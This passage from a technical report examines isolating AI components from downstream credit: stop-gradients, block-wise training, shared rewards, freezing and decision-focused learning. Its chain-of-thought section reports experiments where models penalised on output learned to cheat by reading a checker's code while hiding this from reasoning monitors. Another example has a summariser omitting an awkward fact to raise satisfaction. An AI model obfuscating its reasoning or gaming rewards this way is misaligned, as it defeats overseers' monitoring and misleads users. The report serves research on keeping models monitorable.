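If ordinary models rarely prepare far in advance, preventing them from doing so should reduce their capability only slightly. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features at one position in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They classed features that mainly affected later tokens as pre-cached. A linear map they fitted to predict tokens several positions ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features that serve the immediate prediction. The model's apparent ability to plan ahead seems to come mostly from breadcrumbs, which are features that serve the immediate prediction and also help with later ones. Features at either extreme, with mostly immediate or mostly later effects, were more often related to code and other formal reasoning.

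Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the test tasks. One task was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Probes could read the final answer with more than 90 percent accuracy once the model had counted the last digit, but at earlier counting steps their accuracy was about 50 percent, which is chance. On easier questions, early hidden states did contain a rough guess at the answer. Xu and colleagues add in their conference slides that upcoming tokens quickly become harder to predict from hidden states the further ahead they are.

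These findings suggest that precise long-range plans are rare, but they do not measure pre-caching. In the sine task, for example, an answer ten positions ahead can depend on nine numbers the model has not yet seen. A probe could not read that answer in advance, even though the model had already computed one of its ten terms at the current position. Written reasoning may still reduce the capability lost to isolation, because a model can write down intermediate results for any later position to read. Xu and colleagues did not train myopic models, so this remains a guess.

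A developer who isolates positions for safety would give up foresight that other researchers are trying to add because it improves performance. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues trained transformers to predict several future tokens internally before committing to the next one, and reported large gains on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning test. Some video generators are already trained with a stop-gradient on their stored record of earlier frames, and *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) presents a way to restore the missing gradient.

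### Training a network block by block

In *block-wise local learning*, engineers divide a network's layers into blocks and put a stop-gradient between each block and the next. They give every block except the last a temporary *auxiliary head*, a small network that makes a prediction from the block's output. The error of that prediction trains the block and its head, and the engineers discard the heads after training. Most researchers use this method to save memory or to train blocks on separate machines, but it isolates the blocks whatever their purpose.

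Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, measured the cost in language models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters. All models of a given size saw the same data. End-to-end training reached a loss of 2.771 at the smaller size and 2.418 at the larger, and local training increased the loss by these amounts:

| Model size and number of blocks | Simple auxiliary head | Head with an extra transformer layer | Same head, with the first block also predicting two tokens ahead |
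|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 2 blocks | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 125 million, 4 blocks | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| 400 million, 2 blocks | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 400 million, 4 blocks | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.062 |

Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the loss of capability in every case. The effect of model size was less clear. With four blocks, the larger model lost less capability, but with two blocks it lost more in two of the three designs. Each figure comes from a single training run, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

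The comparison also leaves out the computation that the auxiliary heads use during training. With four blocks and the larger head, the auxiliary heads added 78 percent to the training computation at the smaller size and 39 percent at the larger. An end-to-end run with the same total computation would presumably have reached a lower loss, so the table understates how much capability a developer with a fixed amount of computation would lose by blocking gradients.

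The right-hand column shows that a better local objective can recover part of the lost capability. Predicting two tokens ahead makes the first block preserve information that is useful beyond the next token. The block is still isolated, because its targets come from the training text and not from later blocks' errors. But adding the same requirement to every auxiliary head made the result worse than leaving it out. Moon and colleagues suggest that too little of the network remains after the blocks near the end to use the extra information.

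### Why early blocks fail later ones

Moon and colleagues compared the blocks' own losses and found that the first of four blocks already predicted the next token almost as well as the whole stack. They call this *representation myopia* because each block acts as a complete next-token predictor and does little to prepare features for the blocks above it.

One explanation for the lost capability is that a block trained on a local loss discards information that later blocks need. Suppose an early block in an image classifier is trained to distinguish cats from trucks, with a small auxiliary head reading its output. Colour and texture may be enough for that head. Later layers could use the exact positions of edges to work out shapes, but the small head cannot, so the local loss does not train the block to keep them. Once the block discards them, later blocks cannot recover them.

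Another explanation is that blocking gradients leaves faulty features in lower layers uncorrected. In end-to-end training, the final error reaches both higher and lower layers, so the higher layers help correct the lower ones. Allen-Zhu and Li named this backward feature correction and proved, for restricted classes of functions, that layer-by-layer training cannot match it. Moon and colleagues regard their results as consistent with lost information, but did not directly test which information the blocks had discarded.

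If a block discards information because its capacity is limited, a wider block should lose less. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this is true for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. This fits the two-predictor example, where the conflict over a shared encoder also came entirely from limited capacity.

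An objective that ignores labels can create other problems. Greedy InfoMax, which Löwe and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains each isolated module to distinguish its own output for a nearby part of the same input from several decoys. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* describes Greedy InfoMax's results as competitive with end-to-end training. But when Moon and colleagues added a similar objective to a two-block language model, the penalty from isolation rose to 0.154, compared with 0.028 for the same kind of head without it. The block had learned to encode which document a passage came from and its position in that document, which was enough to rule out the decoys but helped little in predicting words.

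### Results on images

Block-wise training has been studied for longer in image classification. Belilovsky and colleagues developed decoupled greedy learning in 2019 and 2020. It trains isolated blocks of an image network at the same time, each with its own classifier. According to Moon and colleagues, this work showed that such networks can approach the accuracy of end-to-end training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

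Recent results vary widely. *The Price of Locality* (2026) compares training methods on a 108-layer network, and the strongest local method it tests falls well short on the harder datasets. *Learning Without Global Backpropagation via Synergistic Information Distillation* (Ye and Tang, 2025) reports the opposite. In its method, each module refines the previous module's probabilities for the possible labels, and a stop-gradient keeps this training from changing the previous module.

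| Source and dataset | Accuracy with end-to-end training | Accuracy with local training |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Locality*, CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| *The Price of Locality*, Tiny-ImageNet | 67.2% | 55.9% |
| Ye and Tang, CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Ye and Tang, CIFAR-100 | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| Ye and Tang, Tiny-ImageNet | 34.5% | 41.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the end-to-end baseline. Ye and Tang chose a network without residual connections, the shortcuts that make deep networks easier to train, and its end-to-end accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 28 points below the figure in *The Price of Locality*. They report that smaller-scale checks on standard networks also favour their method. But their main comparison only shows that local training can improve a network that is hard to train end to end, not that it can match a network that trains well end to end.

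Their modules are also only partly isolated, because they all take input from the same feature extractor and all of their losses update it. Ye and Tang found in their own tests that the method needs these combined updates.

Other successful methods restore some of the connection between blocks in different ways. *MAN++* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to end-to-end training on ImageNet, but acknowledges that local learning in general still lags significantly behind. It extends an earlier method, MAN, which Moon and colleagues describe as placing a slowly updated copy of the next block's first layer in each block's training path. The gradient passes through this copy, so each block learns to suit the one that follows.

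Overlapping blocks have a similar effect. Laskin and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model whose neighbouring blocks shared a layer and averaged their updates to it. Moon and colleagues report that overlap reduced the loss from 3.76 with fully separate layers to 3.66, close to the 3.62 of ordinary training. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) compares two networks that apply the same layers many times. Limiting gradients to the last eight passes raised the loss by 0.076 in the network where this cut the only gradient path to the earliest layers, and lowered it by 0.014 in the one that kept another path open, though each result comes from one training run.

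These near-matches don't show that strict isolation reduces capability only slightly, because in each of them some downstream error still reaches the upstream layers. Moon and colleagues' language-model results are a better guide, because no gradient crosses between blocks in their experiments.

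## How can credit be blocked when components exchange text and learn from rewards?

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution. A small change in its parameters shifts the probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one, so backpropagation cannot pass through the text. Adding a stop-gradient where the summariser in the customer-service system sends text to the drafting model therefore changes nothing. The summariser can still get credit for the customer's satisfaction, because reward-based training does not need a gradient to pass between the two models.

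### How a shared reward reaches the upstream component

Suppose component A, with parameters θ, writes text t with probability π(t). Component B reads t and writes a reply b with probability q(b | t). Both then receive the same reward R. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts A in the direction that raises the average reward, and it takes three lines to derive that direction:

```
average reward  =  Σ π(t) × q(b | t) × R(t, b)
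slope in θ      =  Σ ∂π(t)/∂θ × q(b | t) × R(t, b)
                =  average of  R(t, b) × ∂log π(t)/∂θ
```

The sums run over all pairs of t and b. The second line holds because θ affects only π. The third uses the identity ∂π/∂θ = π × ∂log π/∂θ, which turns the sum back into an average over texts that A and B produce. The training software can therefore let the system run, multiply the reward by the slope of log π(t), and move θ a small step in that direction. Moving θ along the slope of log π(t) makes t more probable, so text that precedes a high reward becomes more probable relative to text that precedes a low one.

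The last line contains no derivative of B or of the reward. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general rule for systems that mix random choices with differentiable steps. The rule multiplies the gradient of each random choice's log-probability by the sum of all costs downstream of that choice, with those costs treated as constants. Adding a stop-gradient to the reward would therefore have no effect.

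To see the effect on the summariser, suppose it can either include an awkward fact or leave it out:

| Score | Summary with the fact | Summary without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the summary, R_A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Customer satisfaction, R_B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Shared reward, R_A + R_B | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Let p be the probability of omitting the fact, and suppose a single parameter θ sets p through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The average update to θ is p(1 − p) times the reward for omitting the fact minus the reward for including it. At p = 0.5, the shared reward gives an update of 0.25 × 0.3 = +0.075, so the summariser learns to omit the fact. If training uses only R_A, the update is 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so the summariser learns to include it.

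The remedy is therefore to remove B's reward from A's update:

```
joint update to A     =  (R_A + R_B) × ∂log π(t)/∂θ
isolated update to A  =   R_A        × ∂log π(t)/∂θ
```

B can keep learning from R_B. The developer has to make sure that R_A depends only on the summary, for example by having an overseer approve or reject the summary before anyone sees the reply. If the person rating summaries already knows that the customer complained, that knowledge can affect the rating and make R_A depend on R_B.

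Subtracting a baseline such as the average reward is a common refinement, but it does not isolate A. Schulman and colleagues proved that subtracting a quantity that A's text does not influence leaves the expected update unchanged. In the example, subtracting 1.55 from both shared rewards leaves the average update at +0.075. The baseline makes individual updates less noisy, which helps training find the same joint optimum. Removing R_B does change what A learns, because A influences R_B.

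Many current systems have no R_A for the developer to use. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a sequential set-up in which several language models pass text forward in a fixed order, and the reward is typically computed from the last model's output. If the developer removed that reward from the earlier models' updates, those models would have nothing to learn from. *Maestro* (2025), which proposes a finer division of credit, notes that most existing methods for training groups of language models apply the reward to the whole system. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged 84 works on this and related subjects by the kind of reward they use. Ten use a shared reward, 15 a hybrid and only four an individual one, but Zhang selected the works by hand and warns against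 treating the counts as representative of the whole field.

### Reasoning text and final output as two components

The closest test of this kind of isolation in language models comes from research on monitoring. Many models write a *chain of thought*, or reasoning text, before their final output, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that penalising a model for misbehaviour detected this way can teach it to misbehave without showing it in the reasoning text. OpenAI proposed applying penalties only to the final output.

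In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalizing a model's output also affects its reasoning text. In this report's terms, an upstream component A writes the reasoning and a downstream component B writes the output, and the penalty on B's output should not shape A. They found that it does, and called the effect *feedback spillover*.

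The policy-gradient update shows two ways in which this can happen. Write g_A for the slope of the reasoning text's log-probability and g_B for the slope of the output's log-probability given that reasoning. If the reward is a task reward r_task plus a penalty r_pen, which is zero or negative, the ordinary update is:

(r_task + r_pen) × (g_A + g_B)

One leak comes from the product r_pen × g_A. Later text depends on earlier text, so a model that writes "I will read the answer from the file" in its reasoning is more likely to mention the file in its output. When the output is penalized for this, training also makes the reasoning less likely, even though no one scored the reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

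The other leak, parametric spillover, comes from shared parameters. The product r_pen × g_B is meant to change only the output, but the same parameters produce both texts. A model that learns to avoid a subject in one place may avoid it elsewhere too. Giving each component its own reward does not prevent this. For example, *SPICE* (2025) trains one model in two roles, a Challenger that sets questions and a Reasoner that answers them. The roles have separate rewards but share all their weights, so every update to one role also changes the other.

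Each leak has a matching remedy:

- *Mind and face* uses separate models. The "mind" writes the reasoning and the "face" writes the output, so g_A and g_B adjust different parameters. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed this arrangement earlier.
- *Reward targeting* deletes r_pen × g_A, leaving r_task × g_A + (r_task + r_pen) × g_B. The penalty then trains only the output.

When developers combine the two, only r_task × g_A adjusts the mind. The mind is still not myopic, because the task reward depends on the face's answer. If the face handles one style of reasoning better than another, training still pushes the mind towards that style. The combination therefore tests selective credit blocking rather than complete isolation, since it blocks one downstream result and lets another through.

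Using two models also takes more memory and computation, because both sets of parameters have to stay in memory and the face has to process all the earlier text again before it can write. In the discussion under an earlier research note on this work, its authors put the upper limit at twice the computation of a single model. Their unoptimised runs took 30 percent longer. They suggested that a smaller face might reduce the overhead, since its job is easier.

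### What the remedies achieved

Drori and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family in three environments, each designed so that successful training relied on the behaviour the penalty targeted. If a model kept succeeding after its reasoning stopped mentioning the behaviour, the monitor was missing it.

In the *terminal* environment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved a puzzle and submitted its answer by running a checking program. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the only reliable way to find it was to read the program's code. One version penalised the word "verifier" in the output. Another used a language model judge to penalise outputs that mentioned reading the code.

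In the *polynomial* environment, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied if the output contained the fully expanded derivative. The product rule can solve the task without writing out that expression, but the model did not use it before training, even when given examples.

In the *hints* environment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had randomised. Each question came with a hint that gave the answer, such as a remark about what a professor had said. A judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint.

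The detection rate in the table below comes from applying the same test to the reasoning text, which the researchers never used in training. The training reward is the task reward plus the penalty. All figures are approximate averages over ten runs.

| Environment and penalty | Reward with penalty, no remedy | Detection with penalty, no remedy | Reward with both remedies | Detection with both remedies |
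|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, forbidden word | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Terminal, judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Polynomial, forbidden expression | High | Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Hints, judge | High | Low | Near 0 | Similar to training without a penalty |

In the terminal environment, the combination removed the spillover completely without lowering reward. With the judge, detection was 0.17 without a penalty, so the remedies restored it to at least its normal level, which was still low. A reward of 0.53 means the model submitted the right answer at least about half the time, yet the judge found a mention of reading the code in only about a fifth of the reasoning texts. Blocking the penalty's credit keeps training from making the monitor worse, but a monitor that was weak before training will still need to be improved in some other way.

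Each remedy alone also raised detection in the terminal environment, but by less than the two together, as we would expect if both leaks were active.

The polynomial result is harder to interpret. With both remedies, most of the expanded derivatives returned to the reasoning text. But the penalised behaviour here is itself a piece of text, so when it disappears from the reasoning, the model has stopped doing it there rather than hidden it. One of the researchers agreed with a reader who made this point that the environment does not demonstrate obfuscation. The result is still good evidence of leakage, since a penalty on the output changed how the upstream component worked.

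In the hints environment, the remedies did not give a usable result. With the penalty alone, the reward stayed high but the reasoning mentioned the hint much less often. Mind and face and reward targeting, each used without the other, preserved some detection but lowered the reward. Used together, they restored detection to about the level seen without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Because the reward is a sum, a value near zero could come from wrong answers or from right answers whose reward the penalty cancelled. In either case, training had not produced both a mind that reasoned openly about the hint and a face that gave the answer without mentioning it.

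The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning they improve monitorability, task performance, or both, and worsen neither. That description fits two of the three environments.

### Objections to the earlier experiments

The same group (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) had reported a smaller version of this work a few months earlier in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They trained only a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one task, the model had to determine whether an object would set off a detector, and it was penalized for using the word "detector" in its output. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning too. In a version of the terminal task, a penalty on "ground truth" removed the phrase almost entirely from the reasoning without affecting performance. The model still read the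 answer from a variable of that name, but usually called it "the answer" instead.

The researchers tried separate models for reasoning and output, without yet using reward targeting. In the terminal task, only five of the ten runs with separate models had the penalised phrase in their reasoning more often than the ordinary penalty runs. One researcher took this partial fix as some evidence for conditional spillover, which separate models cannot prevent.

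Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied with several caveats. The cheat was easy and probably needed little reasoning. There was only one task, so the model could learn narrow tricks for it. The reward was designed to cause obfuscation, and the judge saw the model's explanation but not the command itself. The researchers had also made the terminal task impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to cheat every time to earn the task reward.

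Shah also questioned how alarming the result was. With the penalty, the judge's score for discussing the code in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 93.8 to 82.6 percent. Perhaps rewards that encourage obfuscation make models less competitive, or perhaps the penalty worked as intended and reduced the cheating. He asked whether the team had found the effect right away or had searched for a setting that produced it.

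lukemarks agreed with the caveats but answered that the effect had not been hard to find. The two penalised phrases were the first ones the team tried. For the judge, they tried several prompts before the output penalty behaved reasonably, and then reported the first that seemed to. A run four times as long, with 40,000 episodes, lowered the judge's score on the reasoning to 0.05 while the model solved 87 percent of the tasks. This weakens the suggestion that obfuscation makes a model less competitive. It also makes it unlikely that the penalty mainly reduced the cheating, since the model could not pass without cheating and passed more often than in the shorter runs.

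Other commenters doubted that the result would hold for larger models. Tomek Korbak expected spillover to shrink as models got larger and were trained more on reasoning. He also pointed out that penalising one word might make the model less likely to write that word anywhere. The researchers said this was their main reason for adding the judge, and that the results with forbidden words should not be trusted on their own.

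The later paper addresses part of this criticism with more tasks, models of up to 14 billion parameters and ten runs per condition, but it does not address Shah's point about easy cheats. Drori and colleagues say that their results are compatible with earlier findings that models do not seem to obfuscate reasoning that they need to write down to complete the task. In their experiments, the models left out things they did not need to write down and sometimes contradicted what they had done, but they did not learn to encode their reasoning secretly. The leak through later text is therefore best established for information that an upstream component can omit without harming the final result. This includes an awkward fact that a summariser leaves out, because the drafting model can write a pleasing reply without it.

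### Independent updates can still carry later rewards

If a shared reward and shared parameters both let credit pass between components, a developer might look for a learning rule that updates each component independently. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) worked out which rules do this. In their example, one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. When bad meat makes customers ill, the angry reviews should change how the second cook works, but not how the other two work.

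Chang and colleagues call two updates independent if knowing one does not allow a shorter description of the other, once the record of the run and the components' previous parameters are known. No program can compute this in general, so they proved that, under stated assumptions, it is equivalent to a test that a developer can apply by drawing the learning algorithm as a causal diagram. The updates fail the test if the algorithm calculates an intermediate quantity and uses it in more than one of them.

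The components in the analysis are the mechanisms that score each possible action. Besides policy-gradient methods, the analysis covers *temporal-difference* methods, which estimate how much reward will follow each action. A single-step method moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the best estimate at the next step. A multi-step method uses the rewards from several later steps.

| Learning rule | Independent updates? | Reason |
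|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No | The actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so all the updates use the same normalising sum |
| Multi-step temporal difference | No | Updates at different steps use the same sum of later returns |
| Single-step temporal difference | Yes, if no two steps in a run lead to the same state | Each update uses only its own reward and the next step's estimate |

To be fully independent, the components must also have separate parameters. This excludes most single-step methods that use neural networks, because their estimates usually come from one shared network. A developer could, however, give each action its own network.

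The normalising sum matters less for a summariser and a drafting model, since each has its own set of probabilities. The sum of later returns is closer to their case because it couples decisions at different steps, much as a shared reward couples two models.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on very small tasks with a method called the cloned Vickrey society, in which actions bid for the right to be chosen. They trained it on a sequence of three decisions, then changed the task so that only the last decision had to change. It adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the bidding method, so separate parameters did not explain the whole advantage. Separate parameters did seem to explain how quickly a method recovered old behaviour. When training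 switched to a second task and then returned to the first, PPO with separate networks recovered about as fast as the bidding method, while ordinary PPO took more than ten times as long.

These benefits help with adaptation but do not make the components myopic. To see why, suppose there are three decisions in a row, with a reward of 1 after the last and nothing before. Every estimate starts at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate with the immediate reward plus the estimate the next step had before the run.

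| After run | Estimate for decision 1 | Estimate for decision 2 | Estimate for decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each update uses information from only one step ahead, but after three runs the final reward has reached the first decision. If a different first decision led to failure, its estimate would stay at zero, and the system would learn to avoid it because of what happens two steps later. The bidding method works in the same way, since each winning action receives the next winner's bid. Rules in John Holland's classifier systems of the 1980s passed reward back similarly. A summariser trained like this would learn to omit the awkward fact as surely as one that received the shared reward directly, but more slowly.

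The same distinction matters for current language-model systems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes M-GRPO, in which a main agent and its sub-agents can be updated independently, but each agent's reward comes from comparing the team's results under different team compositions. More accurate credit of this kind is useful for performance, but it strengthens the signal that isolation is meant to remove, because each agent's reward reflects more precisely how its text affects the final result.

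A developer can make a single-step rule myopic by deleting the next step's estimate, so that each decision is trained only on its own immediate reward. In the tasks that Chang and colleagues used, the reward came only at the end, so this change would have left the earlier decisions with no training signal. To block credit and still train the upstream component, a developer has to give it a useful local objective.

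## What do separate training and freezing achieve, and what do they cost?

Separate training keeps the final result out of an upstream component's training altogether. In the customer-service system, a developer would follow these steps:

1. Choose a local objective for the summariser, such as a rating of how accurately each summary reflects its letter.
2. Train the summariser on that objective alone. The drafting model need not exist yet.
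3. Freeze the summariser.
4. Run the frozen summariser on many letters, and train the drafting model on the summaries it writes.

The drafting model should learn from the summariser's own output rather than from perfect summaries written by people, so that it can learn to cope with the summariser's mistakes. If a third component uses the drafts, the developer also freezes the drafting model and trains the new component on its output.

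For components A and B, with k capped at 2, this procedure gives the same result as the stop-gradient, with t = 1 and a total loss of 4. The two methods differ in their results only if B can change A's inputs.

Suppose A's output t is an estimate of a quantity x, and B's output b raises that quantity, so that x = 1 + 0.2b. A's local loss is (t − x)². A stop-gradient prevents derivatives from passing from B to A, but A still learns from the values of x it observes. Since b = 2t, A converges to the solution of t = 1 + 0.4t, which is about 1.67. If the developer freezes A at t = 1 before connecting B, t stays at 1.

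| Method | A's output t | Actual value of x | A's local loss | B's task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient, A keeps learning | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| A frozen at t = 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 4 |

In the first row, B changed what A learned by changing A's data, which made B's own loss much lower. If B could plan ahead, it would therefore have a control incentive over A's training. Freezing removes this incentive, but A's estimate then stays wrong by 0.4.

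A is only a number, so freezing it also fixes its output. A frozen summariser would still write different summaries for different letters, but the drafting model's replies could no longer change how it writes them. If customers began to write differently, the summaries might get worse until the developer retrained the summariser. Retraining on the new letters would let the drafting model influence the summariser again.

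Freezing also makes testing easier, because engineers deploy the same parameters they tested. It lets several teams build on the same component without changing it for one another.

### Where the long-range optimisation goes

Freezing the summariser does not make the whole system short-sighted, because the developer still has to train the drafting model. This last component will usually be trained on customer satisfaction, so it is now the one optimised for the distant result. In the earlier example, leaving out the awkward fact raised satisfaction by 0.5 points. Even if the frozen summariser includes the fact, the drafting model can omit it from the reply. If that pleases customers just as much, training rewards the omission with the same 0.5 points.

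The developer still benefits, because the fact now appears in the summary, where a reviewer can compare it with the reply. Under joint training, both texts might omit it, and the reviewer would need the original letter to notice. The developer also knows which component to watch.

The component that learns from the outcome does not have to come last. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) presents AgentFlow, a system in which a planner decides what to do next and three other language-model components carry out the steps, check the results and write the answer. The developers froze those three and trained only the planner, using the final outcome as its reward. The long-range optimisation therefore happens in the component that directs the others. Although the frozen components do not change, the planner can learn which instructions get the desired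 result from them. To judge how myopic such a system is, one needs to know which component still learns from the outcome, as well as how much of the system is frozen.

A developer could give the drafting model a local objective too, for example by having raters score each reply for accuracy and courtesy before anyone sends it. No component would then learn from customer satisfaction, and satisfaction would improve only to the extent that raters gave higher scores to the replies that customers found more satisfying.

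### When the local objective misses what the next component needs

Operations researchers have measured how much a local objective worsens decisions in a simple kind of pipeline. A learned model predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times or electricity prices, and a fixed algorithm then finds the best decision for those predictions. Only the predictor is trained. *Prediction-focused* training optimizes it for accurate predictions, which is a local objective. *Decision-focused* training optimizes it for good decisions, usually measured by *regret*, the value lost compared with the best decision for the true quantities.

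*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an algorithm that may choose one of two items. Their true values are 2.5 and 3, so the second is the right choice.

| Predicted values | Squared error | Item chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | Second | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | First | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 4 | 2 | Second | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | Second | 0 |

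The first two predictions are equally accurate, but only the second leads to a bad decision. The last has four times their squared error but does no harm. A perfect predictor would also have no regret, so the objectives conflict only because real predictors make errors. Prediction-focused training makes the errors small on average, while decision-focused training moves them to where they don't affect the decision.

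The last row also shows a drawback of training on decisions. A prediction of 0.5 for an item worth 2.5 gets the maximum score, so an engineer can no longer read the number at the interface as an estimate of the item's value. Component A had the same problem when joint training moved it from 1 to 1.8.

Mandi and colleagues compared prediction-focused training with ten decision-focused methods on seven problems. In one, a linear model predicted the cost of each of the 40 edges in a grid, and an algorithm found the lowest-cost route across it. The researchers generated the true costs from polynomials of increasing degree, which a linear model fits less and less well. With degree 1, where a linear model can capture the true pattern, prediction-focused training had the lowest regret. With degree 2, it tied with the best decision-focused method. From degree 4 upward, decision-focused methods had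 the lowest regret, and with degree 8 all but one of them did better than prediction-focused training.

The local objective, prediction-focused training, did much worse on maps from the video game Warcraft II, where an image network had to predict how hard each square was to cross. Every decision-focused method that the researchers could run had lower regret, and the gap widened as the maps grew from 12 to 30 squares across. The same average error is more likely to change the chosen route on a larger map.

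But training on the outcome did not always help. In a portfolio problem with a limit on risk, prediction-focused training did very well, and four decision-focused methods did worse. In scheduling jobs around real Irish electricity prices, some decision-focused methods did better than prediction-focused training and others did worse. Four of the decision-focused methods also took almost 100 times as long per pass through the training data, because they had to solve the scheduling problem repeatedly during training. Methods that reused stored solutions were considerably faster.

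*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a later tutorial with the same main title, explains when each approach should do better. If the predictor is too simple to capture the true pattern, decision-focused training concentrates the predictor's limited accuracy where it affects the decision. Suppose a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost varies with some feature x, such as the weather. In Liu's example, a driver relying on the straight line that best fits the costs would switch roads at about x = 4, but should switch at about x = 1. A line that fits the data worse can put the switch in the right place.

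If the predictor can capture the true pattern, prediction-focused training may need less data, because a decision reveals little about the prediction behind it. In the table above, three quite different predictions led to the same choice, so training can't distinguish them by their regret, but it can by their squared error.

A developer can sometimes recover the loss by choosing a better local objective. Suppose a shop orders newspapers, and demand is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 copies. Each unsold copy costs 1 and each missed sale costs 3. A predictor trained on squared error gives the average demand, 25, and ordering 25 copies costs 20 on average. Ordering 30 costs 15. The shop should therefore train its predictor to estimate the level that demand stays at or below three quarters of the time. This objective is still local, because training needs only the predictions and the actual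 demand. Liu recommends this kind of target when a decision depends on a threshold or a quantile rather than the average.

The developer has to know what the decision needs, though. In the newspaper example, the two costs are enough to work it out. For a planner that directs several language models, it is much harder to write down what makes a plan useful, as the AgentFlow experiments show. They compared four planners while the other components stayed fixed:

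| Planner | Average change from the untrained planner |
|---|---|
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0 |
| GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, also untrained for this system | +5.8% |
| Qwen model trained to imitate recorded GPT-4o plans | Performance collapsed |
| Qwen model trained on the final outcome | +17.2% |

Imitation is a local objective here because it measures how closely the planner's text matches a recorded example, not whether the task succeeds. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* attributes the collapse to this mismatch. A planner trained only on recordings does not learn to respond to the tool results its own plans produce or to recover from mistakes.

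This is a large loss, but it comes from one weak local objective. The experiment did not include a planner trained on a judge's rating of each plan, which would be a fairer test of isolation. GPT-4o, a stronger component that had not adapted to its neighbours, produced about a third of the gain that came from training a weaker component on outcomes.

### When isolation protects what a component already knows

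Joint training can also make results worse. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied this problem in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Their robots use a vision-language model that has learned about objects and instructions from web images and text. A smaller downstream network, called the action expert, takes the model's internal activations as input and produces the robot's movements.

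The action expert starts with random parameters, so its early gradients are a poor guide to how the vision-language model should change. If they pass through the interface, they can damage what the model has already learned. A robot trained this way might, for example, pick up a piece of rubbish when told to pick up a spoon.

Driess and colleagues blocked these gradients with a stop-gradient at every point where the action expert reads the vision-language model. They also gave the vision-language model its own objective of predicting the robot's movements as a sequence of discrete tokens. In the full version, the vision-language model also kept training on ordinary tasks such as describing images. Both components trained at the same time. The token predictions were used only for training, and the action expert's output controlled the robot.

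Three of the designs they compared separate the effects of the gradient and the objective:

| Gradient from action expert reaches vision-language model? | Vision-language model learns to predict movements? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No, model frozen | No | 0% performance |
| Yes | Yes | Good at clearing a table, but trouble following instructions when putting items in a drawer |
| No | Yes | Best overall in the real-world tests |

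The methods in the first and last rows both block the gradient, but only the last trains the upstream component on an objective that teaches it what the action expert needs. The model had not learned enough from web data about moving a robot, and freezing it prevented it from learning more. Driess and colleagues say that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the vision-language model also learns to predict actions.

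Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the stop-gradient itself. The stop-gradient clearly helped in the drawer task, which took place in a room the robot had never seen. Removing it also lowered performance at clearing a table when the researchers trained one model on data from many kinds of robot. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. A jointly trained model for a single kind of robot cleared the table well, and even without a stop-gradient, continued training on ordinary images and text could restore much of the ability to follow instructions.

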